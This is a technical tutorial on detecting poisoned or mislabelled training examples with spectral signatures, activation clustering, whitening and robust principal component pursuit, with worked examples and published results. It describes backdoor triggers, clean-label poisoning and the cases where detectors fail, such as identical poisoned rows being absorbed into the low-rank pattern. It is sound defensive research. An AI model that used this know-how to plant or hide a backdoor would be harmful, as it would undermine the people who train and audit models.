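# Detecting corrupted or poisoned training examples with robust clustering and matrix factorisation

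## What counts as a corrupted training example, and what a detector must do

Robust matrix factorisation and robust clustering are statistical methods that fit the pattern most of a dataset shares and limit how far a few very large errors can move that fit. Statisticians have studied the general problem of fitting data that contains errors since the 1960s. It now also matters to developers of AI systems, who train models on images, text and code that they collect from the internet or buy from vendors, often without checking them. Some of those examples are wrong by accident, and someone may have added or altered others to change what the trained model does, which is called data poisoning.

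The methods start from a data matrix, a table with one row per training example and one column per feature. A feature can be a raw measurement, such as the brightness of one pixel, or one of the numbers that a trained network computes for the example at a chosen layer. Together, the numbers from that layer form the example's representation. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in many experiments in this field, has 50,000 training images, so its matrix has 50,000 rows. The labels ("bird", "cat" and eight others, with 5,000 images each) are in a separate list.

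### Four shapes of corruption

A faulty sensor or a typing error corrupts single entries and leaves the rest of the row intact. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) gives examples from a table of 297 cars, in which one model has an acceleration time of 0 seconds. Another car, a small Fiat, has a recorded width that is normal for cars in general but too small for a car with its top speed and acceleration, so checking one column at a time misses the error. Even a small share of wrong entries can affect most rows. If each entry is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, a row of *d* entries contains at least one wrong entry with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^*d*. When ε is 5%, this probability is 51% for a table with 14 columns and 97% for one with 70, so a method that discards every affected row would have almost no data left to fit in the larger table.

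In other datasets an entire row is wrong, as when an experiment fails or a malicious user submits an invented record. In the usual model, a fraction 1 − ε of the rows come from a clean distribution and the remaining fraction ε can be arbitrary. Versions of this model differ in what the adversary who chooses the bad rows can see and change. In the classical version, due to the statistician Peter Huber, the adversary can only add rows, without seeing the clean ones. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use a stronger adversary, who inspects the whole dataset and replaces up to a fraction ε of its rows with arbitrary ones. Someone who can download a public dataset before tampering with it is closer to this stronger adversary.

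Mislabelling an example does not change its row in the feature matrix. A photograph of a dog labelled "cat" has an ordinary row for a dog photograph, and that row is unusual only among the rows labelled "cat". A detector must therefore use the labels, either by examining the examples under one label at a time or by comparing each example's label with those of its neighbours.

The remaining kind of corruption is a group of poisoned rows that resemble one another. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added a small mark, sometimes a single pixel, to images of one class and gave them the label of another, for instance labelling marked planes "bird". They needed 250 such images, or 5% of the target label's images and 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The trained network then put close to 90% of marked test images in the attacker's class. This is a backdoor,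 a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains the attacker's pattern, called the trigger. The rows labelled "bird" now consist of a large population of birds and a small one of marked planes. The planted rows need not be extreme individually, but a detector can find them by a direction they share, which Tran and his co-authors call a spectral signature.

Security researchers usually classify attacks by what the attacker changes. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes attacks that alter only labels, only features, or both. The plane-and-bird backdoor alters both. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack clean-label poisoning when the attacker has no control over labels. People are bad at spotting it. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an inspection study by Zeng's group, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the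 poisoned images whose labels were unchanged.

The number of entries an error affects can also depend on what the matrix contains. Altering one pixel corrupts a single entry in a matrix of pixel values. In a matrix of a network's representations, the same alteration can disturb the entire row, because the network computes each number from many pixels.

### One wrong entry in a small matrix

A small dataset has five examples with two features each: (−2, −2), (−1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). When these examples are the rows of a matrix, every row is a multiple of (1, 1). The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows from which all its rows can be built by scaling and adding, so this matrix has rank one.

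The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one layers, ordered from largest to smallest. Each layer consists of a direction of length one, a list of multipliers (one per row) and a singular value that gives the layer's size. Here there is only one layer, with direction (0.71, 0.71), multipliers (−0.63, −0.32, 0, 0.32, 0.63) and singular value √20, about 4.47. Keeping the first *k* layers of a larger matrix gives the rank-*k* matrix closest to it in squared error.

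The covariance of two columns measures how they vary together. It is the average product of their deviations from their means. In the example, all four entries of the covariance matrix equal 2. The variance along the direction (0.71, 0.71) is 4, which is the squared singular value divided by the number of rows, five. The variance in the perpendicular direction is zero.

Corrupting one entry changes the row (0, 0) to (0, 8). The matrix now has rank two, and the variance of its second column rises from 2 to 12.24. The direction of the best rank-one fit in squared error changes from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.15, 0.99), which is nearly parallel to the second axis. A row's residual is the row minus the fit's prediction for it, and the table gives the length of each residual.

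| Observed row | Residual from the squared-error fit | Residual from the clean line |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, −2) | 1.68 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.84 | 0 |
| (0, 8), corrupted | 1.21 | 5.66 |
| (1, 1) | 0.84 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 1.68 | 0 |

Ranking the rows by their residuals from the ordinary fit would put two clean examples ahead of the corrupted one. This happens because the ordinary fit minimises the sum of squared residuals. That sum is 5.66², or 32, for the clean line, all of it from the corrupted row, but only 8.5 for a line tilted towards that row, which spreads small errors over all the rows. The larger the corruption, the more tilting reduces the sum. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009) note in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* that a single grossly corrupted entry can move the fitted matrix arbitrarily far from the true one.

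Minimising the sum of unsquared residual lengths keeps this fit on the clean line, where the total is 5.66, compared with 6.23 for the tilted fit. But once the wrong entry exceeds about 8.5, the bad row is longer than the four non-zero clean rows combined, and it pulls the unsquared fit off the clean line too.

Averages behave in the same way. The wrong entry moves the mean of the second column from 0 to 1.6, and a larger error would move it further, without limit. The median moves from 0 to 1, but a larger error would not move it further. Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown value, the smallest fraction of rows that must be replaced to move an estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing a single row is enough for the mean, however long the table, while the median requires replacing about half the rows.

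### Recovering the pattern, finding the culprits, training a sound model

Papers on corrupted data often use the word "robust" for three different goals. The first is to recover the mean, subspace or cluster centres that the clean rows alone would have given. The second is to identify the corrupted examples. The third is to produce a model that is accurate on ordinary inputs and does not do what the attacker wanted.

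An algorithm can recover an accurate estimate without identifying the corrupted rows. In a table with 10,000 features, each of variance one, a clean row lies about 100 from the mean. If 1% of the rows are planted at distance 100, all in the same direction, none is farther out than a typical clean row, but together they move the mean by a full standard deviation. Diakonikolas and Kane call this the central difficulty in high dimensions, because outliers can shift the mean significantly even when they can't be picked out one by one. Robust estimation algorithms therefore look for the excess variance that a harmful group must create. The algorithm in *Outlier-Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Estimation via Iterative Filtering* (2019) aims to remove only the "important outliers". *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (2021) proves that if the clean rows have bounded variance and a filter of this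 kind finds nothing to remove, the corruptions cannot have moved the mean much. The estimate is then sound even though the corrupted rows are still in the table.

Such an estimate is also only approximate. When the clean data come from a normal distribution in which every feature has variance one, no method can guarantee an error below the order of ε, even with unlimited data, because an adversary can choose bad rows that make two different clean distributions produce the same mixture.

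Identifying every planted row does not guarantee recovery, because Diakonikolas and Kane's stronger adversary can also delete clean rows, and removing the planted rows does not restore them.

Recovering the clean pattern correctly does not protect the model either. In *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010) prove that, when whole examples are corrupt, their method finds both the clean subspace and the outliers, as long as there are not too many outliers. The guarantee excludes corrupted points that lie inside the clean subspace, which no method could identify from the geometry. A planted row (1.5, 1.5) in the five-row matrix would be such a point, because its residual is zero and it does not move the line. If the row has a false label, a classifier trained on the table still learns from that label.

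Some defences aim for a sound model without removing any training examples. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Anti-Backdoor Learning, which is meant to train a clean model directly on poisoned data, and Neural Attention Distillation, which repairs a backdoored network using a small clean subset. According to the survey, most defences of this kind are largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy attacks.

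### Recall, precision and attack success

Recall is the share of corrupted examples that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are corrupted. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that the detector flags, although Han and colleagues use the term for the share of removed examples that were clean, which is one minus the precision. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. For attacks without a trigger, which aim at one particular test image, researchers repeat the whole experiment and count the runs in which the model assigns that image to the attacker's class.

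These numbers can diverge in practice. Han and colleagues planted 500 clean-label poisons among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared several filters over 20 runs. In the bullseye polytope attack, the poisons surround the target image in the network's representation. In gradient matching, they push the network's training in the direction the attacker wants. EPIC drops examples that are isolated during training, Deep k-NN flags an example whose label does not match its neighbours' labels, and SAGE, their own method, compares each example with a few expert-verified ones. The table gives averages for one strength of perturbation.

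| Attack | Filter | Poisons found, of 500 | Images removed | Attack success before and after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye polytope | EPIC | 481 | 9,237 | 100% → 15% | 94.6% |
| Bullseye polytope | Deep k-NN | 176 | 363 | 100% → 0% | 93.9% |
| Gradient matching | EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 95% → 5% | 87.9% |
| Gradient matching | Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 95% → 10% | 90.1% |
| Gradient matching | SAGE | 480 | 897 | 95% → 5% | 89.9% |

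The bullseye polytope attack still succeeded in three of twenty runs against a filter with 96% recall, but in none against a filter with 35% recall. Twenty runs are too few to rank the two filters, but they show that recall alone does not determine whether an attack succeeds. The gradient-matching results call for more caution. Undefended models reached 94.9% accuracy there, and every defended model scored at least four points lower, even where the filter had removed less than half a percent of the images. Removing so few images is unlikely to lower accuracy that much. Some other difference between the training runs may be responsible, and may also explain part of the fall in attack success.

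Attack success can also fall because the model performs poorly overall. In the same paper, a filter called FLARE cut the success rate of one backdoor from 90% to 7%, but the resulting model was only 55% accurate. High accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors either. The backdoored networks of Tran and colleagues scored 92–93% on ordinary test images, as a clean network does.

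A detector's precision depends heavily on how rare the corrupted examples are. Suppose 250 of 1,000,000 training examples are poisoned, and a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags about 238 of the poisoned examples and about 9,998 of the 999,750 clean ones, so 2.3% of the roughly 10,235 flagged examples are poisoned. A developer who deletes every flagged example loses 1% of the clean data and leaves about a dozen poisoned examples in the training set. If people inspect the flagged examples instead, they have to check about 43 for each poisoned one they find. The false-positive rate would have to drop to about one in 4,200 to raise the precision to one half.

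The same detector has a precision of 83% on a single CIFAR-10 label with 5,000 clean images and 250 poisoned ones. Its precision is higher there only because the poison fraction is almost 200 times higher. Precision measured on a heavily poisoned benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on a large web collection, where the poison fraction may be much lower. Han and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, by buying expired internet domains that the set links to.

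### What the defender has to work with

Many defences need a set of examples known to be clean. Several well-known methods use 100 to 1,000 images, and one uses 20% of the training data by default, which on CIFAR-10 means 10,000 verified images. The purity of the set matters more than its size. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that finds 99.95% of poisoned images by comparing suspect images with 100 clean ones. When one of those 100 images was poisoned, the detector found 3.11%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. In a test of a method for removing backdoors, eight poisoned images in a trusted set of 1,000 raised the attack success rate from 13% to 82%.

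Contamination of this kind happens easily. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a random draw of 100 examples has a 63% chance of including at least one poison. If one example in 4,000 is poisoned, the chance is 2.5%. SAGE avoids the need for an all-clean set by also using verified poisons. Its standard setting uses 20 clean images and two poisons, which someone must already have found.

A defender may not have an estimate of the poison fraction. The algorithm of Tran and colleagues uses an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples to decide how many to remove, so a bound that is too low leaves poisoned examples in the data and one that is too high removes clean ones. The guarantee of Xu and colleagues also requires only an upper bound. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) gives an algorithm that needs no prior estimate, but it is designed to estimate a mean, not to decide which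 training examples to delete.

The last resource is the ability to retrain the model. Tran's procedure trains the network twice, first on the suspect data to obtain representations and then from scratch on the examples the filter keeps. SAGE takes about half an hour to train a separate network for its comparisons and four minutes to screen 50,000 images, but the developer still has to train the final model on the cleaned data. Identifying the poisoned examples does not repair a model that has already learned from them. A developer who cannot retrain has to repair the existing model instead, and repair methods such as Neural Attention Distillation again require a small set of clean examples.

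## Choosing the representation to test

A robust factorisation can only find corruption that changes the data matrix, and a developer can fill that matrix in several ways. It can hold the raw inputs, activations from a hidden layer of the network trained on the suspect data, or embeddings from a separate model that never saw that data. It can also hold gradients, which record how training on each example would change the network's weights.

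Raw inputs require no extra computation, and a flagged entry is easy to check because it is still a familiar quantity, such as a car's width or a pixel's brightness. They are the natural choice for tables of measurements but have done badly on photographs.

### Pixels and learned representations

Tran and colleagues took 5,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and 500 poisoned ones under the same label, and projected each image onto the direction of largest variance. The two groups separated enough for detection in the network's representations, but not in the pixels. The lengths of the representation vectors separated the groups only partly, with substantial overlap. Training normally flips and shifts images at random, which moves the attacker's mark around, so the researchers also switched this off and reran their detector on the pixels, but the signal was still too weak.

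In raw pixels, variation in brightness can outweigh a one-pixel mark. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, recolouring one pixel moves the image's row by at most √3, or about 1.7, while brightening the whole photograph by 0.1 moves it by 5.5. A group that makes up a share ε of the rows, and whose mean lies a distance Δ from the mean of the other rows, adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two means. Recolouring one pixel in 500 of 5,500 images therefore adds at most 0.25. If overall brightness varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.1, it contributes about 31, so the direction of largest variance will reflect brightness.

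The gap is just as wide on MNIST, a simpler collection of handwritten digits. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, stamped a small pattern on some digits, labelled them as the next digit up, and split the images under each label into two clusters. With 10% of each class poisoned, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 15.8% on the pixels and 99.96% on the network's last hidden layer. Clustering the pixels put only 58.6% of images in the right group, whereas flagging nothing would have scored 90%. When a third of each class was poisoned, the F1 score on pixels rose to 86%. The pixels contain a trace of the attack, but the poisoned group has to be large before it outweighs ordinary variation in handwriting.

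Tran's group attributes the difference to training. A mark that appears only on images labelled "bird" strongly predicts that label, so training strengthens the network's response to it, and a one-pixel signal ends up shifting the whole representation. Their measurements fit this account. The largest singular value of the centred bird representations was 1,194 without the marked planes and 1,613 with them. For cats, it was 1,017 without the marked cars and 1,884 with them.

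Another explanation, from Chen and colleagues, is that a poisoned image still resembles its original class and the network has learned to tell that class from the target. To look into this, they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with marked 4s, 5s and 6s. The poisoned images' representations lay close to those of ordinary 4s, 5s and 6s. The 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from one another, presumably because the network never had to tell them apart.

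The two explanations differ on clean-label backdoors, where a poisoned image labelled "bird" really is a bird. Resemblance to another class would not explain why such an image stands apart, but amplification would, provided that the network has come to rely on the mark.

### Learning from the suspect data

The representation exposes the backdoor because the network has learned it, so a partly learned backdoor is harder to detect. Tran's main results include eight runs with 250 poisoned images each. The filter removed every poisoned image in the four runs where the backdoor worked on at least 97% of marked test images. In the run where the backdoor worked on 74%, which is still dangerous, the filter missed 57 poisoned images.

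Learning the representation from the suspect data makes wrong labels harder to detect. A classifier's last step divides the final representation into regions, one per label. Once the network has learned to call a particular dog photograph "cat", that photograph's representation must lie in the cat region, where it no longer looks out of place. The last layers therefore become less useful for finding false labels as the network memorises those labels more thoroughly.

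A separately trained model avoids this because it was not trained on the false labels. It will place the dog photograph among other photographs of dogs, where the label "cat" stands out. It should also expose many backdoors that rely on changed labels, since a marked plane labelled "bird" still looks like a plane.

However, nothing in a separate model's training would have taught it the trigger. A single odd pixel may barely change the image's embedding, and in a clean-label backdoor attack the image has no false label that would expose it. In text, the trigger's position may matter too. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant text into documents or removed some of the original text. They measured the change in the embedding by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right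 angles. Changes at the start of a document reduced the similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end. In one of Chen's experiments, the trigger was the invented word "travelerthehorse" at the end of film reviews, and the network trained on those reviews separated the poisoned ones perfectly. The last word of a long review might have little effect on a general-purpose embedding, although Lee's experiments did not include backdoor triggers.

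### What gradients add

A gradient depends on both the input and the label. Suppose the last step of a classifier multiplies the representation *h* by a table of weights and converts the result into probabilities *p*. The gradient for those weights is the prediction error multiplied by the representation, (*p* − *y*)*h*ᵀ, where *y* is 1 for the given label and 0 for the others. If the network gives a dog photograph the probabilities 0.95 for "dog", 0.03 for "cat" and 0.02 for "bird", the error vector has length 0.06 when the label is "dog" and 1.36 when it is "cat". The mislabelled example's gradient is therefore about 22 times as long. This advantage disappears if the network later memorises the wrong label, because the error then shrinks towards zero.

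Gradients are also unwieldy for large language models. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that the full gradient of a seven-billion-parameter model takes up about 25 gigabytes, and argue that each example's effect is spread so thinly over the weights that noise hides it. A training example's gradient is also averaged over the tokens (words or word fragments) of its response and shrinks as the response gets longer, so ranking examples by gradient size favours short responses.

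Their alternative, RepT, takes 14 kilobytes per example. It joins the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to the gradient with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response. RepT then searches for training examples that resemble a bad output, so someone must already have observed that output.

### Which layer to read

In image classifiers, late layers have worked best. Tran's network had 15 residual units, which are blocks of layers that add their input to their output. The detector succeeded on many of the later units, and on average it removed the most poisoned images at the second-to-last one. Chen's group found that using the last hidden layer alone gave better detection on MNIST than combining it with earlier layers, which respond to low-level features such as edges. But Tran's group could rank the layers only because they knew which images were poisoned. A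 defender doesn't know this and would do better to test several late layers than to rely on the position that worked best in another network.

The evidence on language models is less clear. *DUP* (2025) shows clean and poisoned texts thoroughly mixed at layer 1 of a model but in distinct clusters at layer 5. *Plato's Form* (2026) cites earlier studies that place backdoors mainly in the intermediate layers. By contrast, *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) examined the lowest layers of BERT, an older language model, and found that the backdoor was closely tied only to weight changes in the word-embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. These findings are compatible because an altered vector for a trigger word feeds into every later layer, so the weights can change in the embedding layer while the poisoned examples separate higher up.

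Li and colleagues choose a layer without using known poisons. On a small set of examples, they compare each layer's representations with those of the previous layer and take the layer where the similarity is lowest. If there is no clear minimum, they use the last layer, which usually gave strong results.

### Splitting, centring and scaling

Most detectors for labelled data examine one label at a time. Across all of CIFAR-10, the largest directions of variance probably separate birds from trucks rather than clean images from poisoned ones. Splitting the data by label also raises the poison fraction. By the formula above, 250 marked planes add 0.045Δ² to the variance among the images labelled "bird", but only 0.005Δ² across the full training set.

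Centring subtracts the mean row from every row. Without it, the leading direction mostly describes what all the rows have in common. The mean of Tran's bird representations has length 78.8, so with 5,000 rows the uncentred matrix's largest singular value is at least √5,000 × 78.8, or about 5,570. After centring, the largest singular value is 1,194. Poisoned rows shift the mean (the marked planes moved it by 6.2), but centring still preserves the distances between rows because it subtracts the same vector from each one.

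Scaling does change those distances. In a table that mixes centimetres and seconds, the column with the largest numbers would dominate, so analysts usually divide each column by its standard deviation. But a gross error inflates the standard deviation, which makes the error look somewhat smaller after scaling. In the second column of the earlier five-row example, the wrong entry of 8 lies only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, and with five rows no entry can lie more than 2 away, however wrong it is. The median distance from the median is a safer unit. The wrong entry lies 3.5 of these units from the median, and an entry of 80 would lie 39.5 away.

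Whitening rescales the data so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that poisoned images often differ from clean ones in directions where the representations vary little, and whitening amplifies these differences. Whitening needs a robust estimate of the clean covariance, because an ordinary estimate includes the variance that the poisoned rows create, and using it would shrink the differences between poisoned and clean examples.

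### How many directions to keep

The representations in *SPECTRE* have 4,096 columns, but each label has only 5,000 clean rows. Robust covariance estimation needs a number of rows that grows with the square of the number of columns, and 4,096² is about 17 million. Hayase and colleagues therefore keep only the leading directions of variance before whitening the representations.

No fixed number of directions worked for all their attacks. Against one clean-label attack with 500 poisoned images, the method worked only with 55 or fewer directions, because the clean data are too irregular in the later ones. Against a weak pixel attack with 31 poisoned images, it needed at least 85, because the poisoned images differed from the clean ones only in much later directions. Keeping 20 directions removed 76.5% of the poisoned images on average but none in the worst case. With 100 directions, the figures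 were 86.8% and 4%. The researchers then used the data to choose the number. For each candidate number, they removed the most suspicious rows, whitened all the data with the covariance of the remaining rows, and computed the average outlier score. They kept the number with the highest average score, which removed 98.2% of the poisoned images on average and 87.1% in the worst case.

Chen's group reduced the data to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which finds statistically independent directions. This worked better than principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variance. Six or fourteen dimensions worked about as well as ten.

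Another common rule keeps enough directions to cover, say, 98% of the variance, but this can discard useful information. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that in some of its 21 language models, two directions were enough to reach 98% at one layer, whether the layer had 1,024 columns or 5,120. Information about which language a text was in had moved to the directions that the rule discards, and a trace of poisoning could be lost in the same way.

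### Length, topic and position in text embeddings

Such lopsided representations are called anisotropic. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two quick checks for them: the average cosine similarity of randomly paired examples, and the ratio of the mean row's length to the mean length of the rows. Values near one indicate that a shared direction dominates. For the rows (10, 1) and (10, −1), the cosine similarity is 0.98 and the ratio is 0.995, even though the rows point in opposite directions after centring.

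The dominant directions of text embeddings often reflect text length. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) embedded 915,225 Reddit comments with three models. The first direction accounted for 32% of the variance in DeBERTa, a general language model whose token vectors they averaged, and 3–4% in two models trained to compare sentences. They then cut 20,000 long comments to different lengths, which kept the commenters and topics the same. Under DeBERTa, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. One of the sentence models was almost unaffected, but the other showed an even larger rise, so training for sentence comparison didn't reliably prevent the effect.

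A detector that looks for unusual directions in such data may just flag the shortest or longest texts. Centring is not enough, because it moved the length signal into the new leading directions. Rescaling every centred row to unit norm adds another problem, because it gives an ordinary text near the mean the same norm as an outlier. In a set of 293 short stories, centring and then rescaling reversed the sign of a real difference between stories written with and without AI help. Liu and Shu had more success comparing texts within five bands of similar length, which is the same idea as splitting images by label.

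How strongly an embedding encodes text length depends on the model. *SPARTA* (2025) found a column in one embedding whose correlation with text length was −0.956 over 790 texts. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found that no column or principal component of another embedding correlated strongly with length over 4,410 examples. These correlations are quick to compute on the data at hand.

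Position can produce a dominant direction too. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters and found that the first token's vector often grows to a thousand or more times its usual norm in the middle layers, largely regardless of the text. They prove that one such row must dominate the matrix of a text's token vectors. A dataset matrix has one row per text, but the effect can carry over if each row is an average over tokens. A first-token vector with a norm of 1,000 contributes 100 to the average of a ten-token text and 10 to that of a hundred-token text, so the leading direction would again measure text length. Leaving the first token out of the average prevents this.

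Topic and origin also affect which texts look similar. In one of the Reddit forums, how closely each week's comments followed a single leading direction explained 78% of the weekly variation in similarity between discussion threads. Liu and Shu interpret this direction as the news agenda. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) shows that texts can cluster by source or language instead of content, and that removing the directions that predict the source restores clusters by content. But if all the poisoned texts came from one website, removing the directions that identify the website could also remove the evidence of poisoning. The removal may also be incomplete. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026), information about such unwanted attributes could often still be recovered from the embeddings after treatment.

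### Matching the representation to the corruption

Experiments directly support the entries below for backdoors with changed labels. The entries for wrong records and mislabelled examples are inferred from how each representation works, so a developer should check them on data with planted errors.

| Corruption | Representation to try | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Single wrong entries in a table | Raw features, each column scaled by a median-based measure | A network would mix one wrong entry into many numbers |
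| Whole wrong records | Raw features for tables; embeddings from a separate model for images and text | The bad records had no part in shaping the representation |
| Mislabelled examples | Embeddings from a separate model, compared with the labels | A network trained on the false labels may have absorbed them |
| Backdoor with changed labels | Late layer of the network trained on the suspect data, one label at a time | Training amplifies the trigger, and the example still resembles its original class |
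| Clean-label backdoor | The same layers, whitened with a robust covariance estimate | A separate model may see only an ordinary example of its label |
| Text behind a bad output that someone has already observed | Hidden states joined to their gradients | The pair reflects both the prompt and the response that training encouraged |

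## Separating a low-rank pattern from gross errors

A robust factorisation splits the data matrix into a common pattern and a set of errors. It assumes that the pattern has low rank, meaning that every clean row is a weighted sum of the same few basic rows. The errors can be of any size, but they must be confined to a small share of the entries or rows.

### Principal component pursuit

Candès and colleagues write the data matrix as *X* = *L* + *S*, where *L* is the low-rank pattern and *S* holds the errors. The obvious approach is to look for the split in which *L* has the lowest rank and *S* has the fewest non-zero entries. That would mean trying an astronomical number of sets of entries, so they replace both counts with sums and solve

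minimise ‖*L*‖∗ + λ‖*S*‖₁ subject to *X* = *L* + *S*.

They call this principal component pursuit. The first term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of *L*. It stands in for the rank, which is the number of nonzero singular values. The second term is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *S* and stands in for the number of wrong entries. Both terms are convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall, and minimising them tends to set small singular values of *L* and small entries of *S* to exactly zero.

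The weight λ sets how heavily errors are penalised relative to the complexity of the pattern. The usual choice for a matrix with *N* rows and *d* columns is 1 divided by the square root of the larger of *N* and *d*, which is 0.014 for 5,000 images with 4,096 features each. This choice requires no estimate of the rank or the number of errors.

In the five-row matrix from the first section, one wrong entry turned the row (0, 0) into (0, 8). With five rows, λ is 1/√5, or 0.447, and the possible splits have the following objective values.

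| Split | Nuclear norm of *L* | λ × size of *S* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in *L* | 11.60 | 0 | 11.60 |
| Best squared-error line in *L*, the rest in *S* | 8.69 | 3.18 | 11.87 |
| Everything in *S* | 0 | 8.94 | 8.94 |
| Clean line in *L*, the single wrong entry in *S* | 4.47 | 3.58 | 8.05 |

The last split has the lowest objective value of all possible splits, however large the wrong entry becomes. Each extra unit of error adds 0.447 to the objective if it goes into *S*, but almost 1 if the error is large and goes into *L*. By contrast, the fit that minimised unsquared residual lengths moved away from the clean line once the entry exceeded about 8.5. Principal component pursuit also repairs the data, restoring the third row to its original (0, 0) in *L*.

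### Solving it by repeated shrinking

General-purpose convex solvers could handle only about 100 rows and columns on a personal computer when Lin, Chen and Ma (2010), in *The Augmented Lagrange Multiplier Method for Exact Recovery of Corrupted Low-Rank Matrices*, described a faster algorithm. It keeps a running matrix *Y*, which accumulates the mismatch between *X* and *L* + *S*, and a positive number β. Starting with *S* and *Y* at zero, a simple version works as follows:

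1. Compute the singular values of *X* − *S* + *Y*/β and subtract 1/β from each, stopping at zero. The result is the new *L*.
2. Move every entry of *X* − *L* + *Y*/β towards zero by λ/β, stopping at zero. The result is the new *S*.
3. Add β(*X* − *L* − *S*) to *Y*.
4. Repeat until *X* − *L* − *S* is negligible.

For the five-row matrix, a rule that Candès and colleagues use gives β = 0.125, so the first step subtracts 8 from each singular value, stopping at 0. This reduces the two values from 8.69 and 2.91 to 0.69 and 0. The second step moves each entry towards 0 by 3.58, and only the wrong entry is large enough to stay non-zero, with a value of 3.80. After one pass, *S* therefore has the error in the right place. Later passes raise that entry to 8 as *Y* accumulates the remaining mismatch.

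Lin and colleagues prove that this scheme converges if β never decreases and does not grow too fast, but they give no rate of convergence. The slowest step is the singular value decomposition, which is done once per pass. In a simulation by Candès and colleagues, a rank-50 matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns had 100,000 wrong entries, a tenth of the total. The algorithm found exactly 100,000 errors and recovered *L* with a relative error of about two in a million, using 16 decompositions and 14 seconds on a workstation of the time. A real surveillance video of 200 frames took 806 passes and 43 minutes.

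Much recent work avoids the repeated decompositions by writing *L* as a product of two thin matrices. Gong, Lai and Ma (2026), in *Certifying optimality in nonconvex robust PCA*, study a version that minimises the sum of absolute residuals. The factorisation makes the problem non-convex, so the starting point matters. According to *Conformalized Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2026), non-convex methods can match the statistical guarantees of the nuclear norm with much less computation if they are suitably initialised and regularised. *Robust Principal Component Analysis via ℓ₀ Alternating Minimization* (2026) returns to counting the wrong entries directly, and reports that its algorithm outperforms earlier ones most clearly at locating those entries, which is the part that matters for a detector.

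### Spread-out patterns and scattered errors

A matrix with one non-zero entry is both rank one and sparse, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether that entry is pattern or error. To exclude such cases, Candès and colleagues require the pattern to be spread over many rows and columns, a condition called incoherence. In the singular value decomposition of *L*, each row has one multiplier per layer. The sum of the squares of a row's multipliers measures how much the pattern depends on that row, and the average of these sums over all *N* rows is *r*/*N*, where *r* is the rank. No row's sum may exceed μ times this average, where μ is the incoherence parameter. The same limit applies to the columns, and a further condition prevents single entries from standing out. The lowest possible value of μ is 1, for a perfectly even pattern. In the clean five-row matrix, the sums are 0.4, 0.1,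 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The largest is twice the average of 0.2, so μ is 2.

The errors must not form a pattern. Suppose a 400 × 400 matrix contains 16,000 errors of size 1, so that a tenth of its entries are wrong and λ is 1/20. The errors can be scattered at random with random signs, or they can fill 40 identical rows orthogonal to the clean ones.

| Arrangement of the 16,000 errors | Cost of putting them in *S* | Their own nuclear norm |
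|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 800 | about 2,150 |
| 40 identical rows | 800 | 126 |

Scattered errors would add hundreds of directions to the low-rank pattern, which carries a large penalty. Identical rows add only one direction, so principal component pursuit treats them as part of the pattern. A group of *m* identical rows adds λ*md* to the objective if placed in the sparse part *S*, and √(*md*) if placed in the low-rank part *L*. The rows therefore move into *L* once *md* exceeds the larger of *N* and *d*. With *N* = 5,000 images and *d* = 4,096 features, two identical poisoned rows are enough.

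Similarly, in the surveillance video, the method put moving pedestrians in *S* but put one person who stood still throughout in *L*, along with the airport hall. A group of poisoned examples that all carry the same trigger may also end up in *L* instead of *S*.

The main theorem of Candès and colleagues therefore assumes that the wrong entries are in random positions, though their values and signs can be arbitrary. For an *N* × *N* matrix, recovery is exact with probability close to one if the rank is at most a constant times *N*/(μ(log *N*)²) and at most a constant fraction of the entries are wrong. The theorem doesn't specify these constants, so the simulations are a better guide to what the method tolerates.

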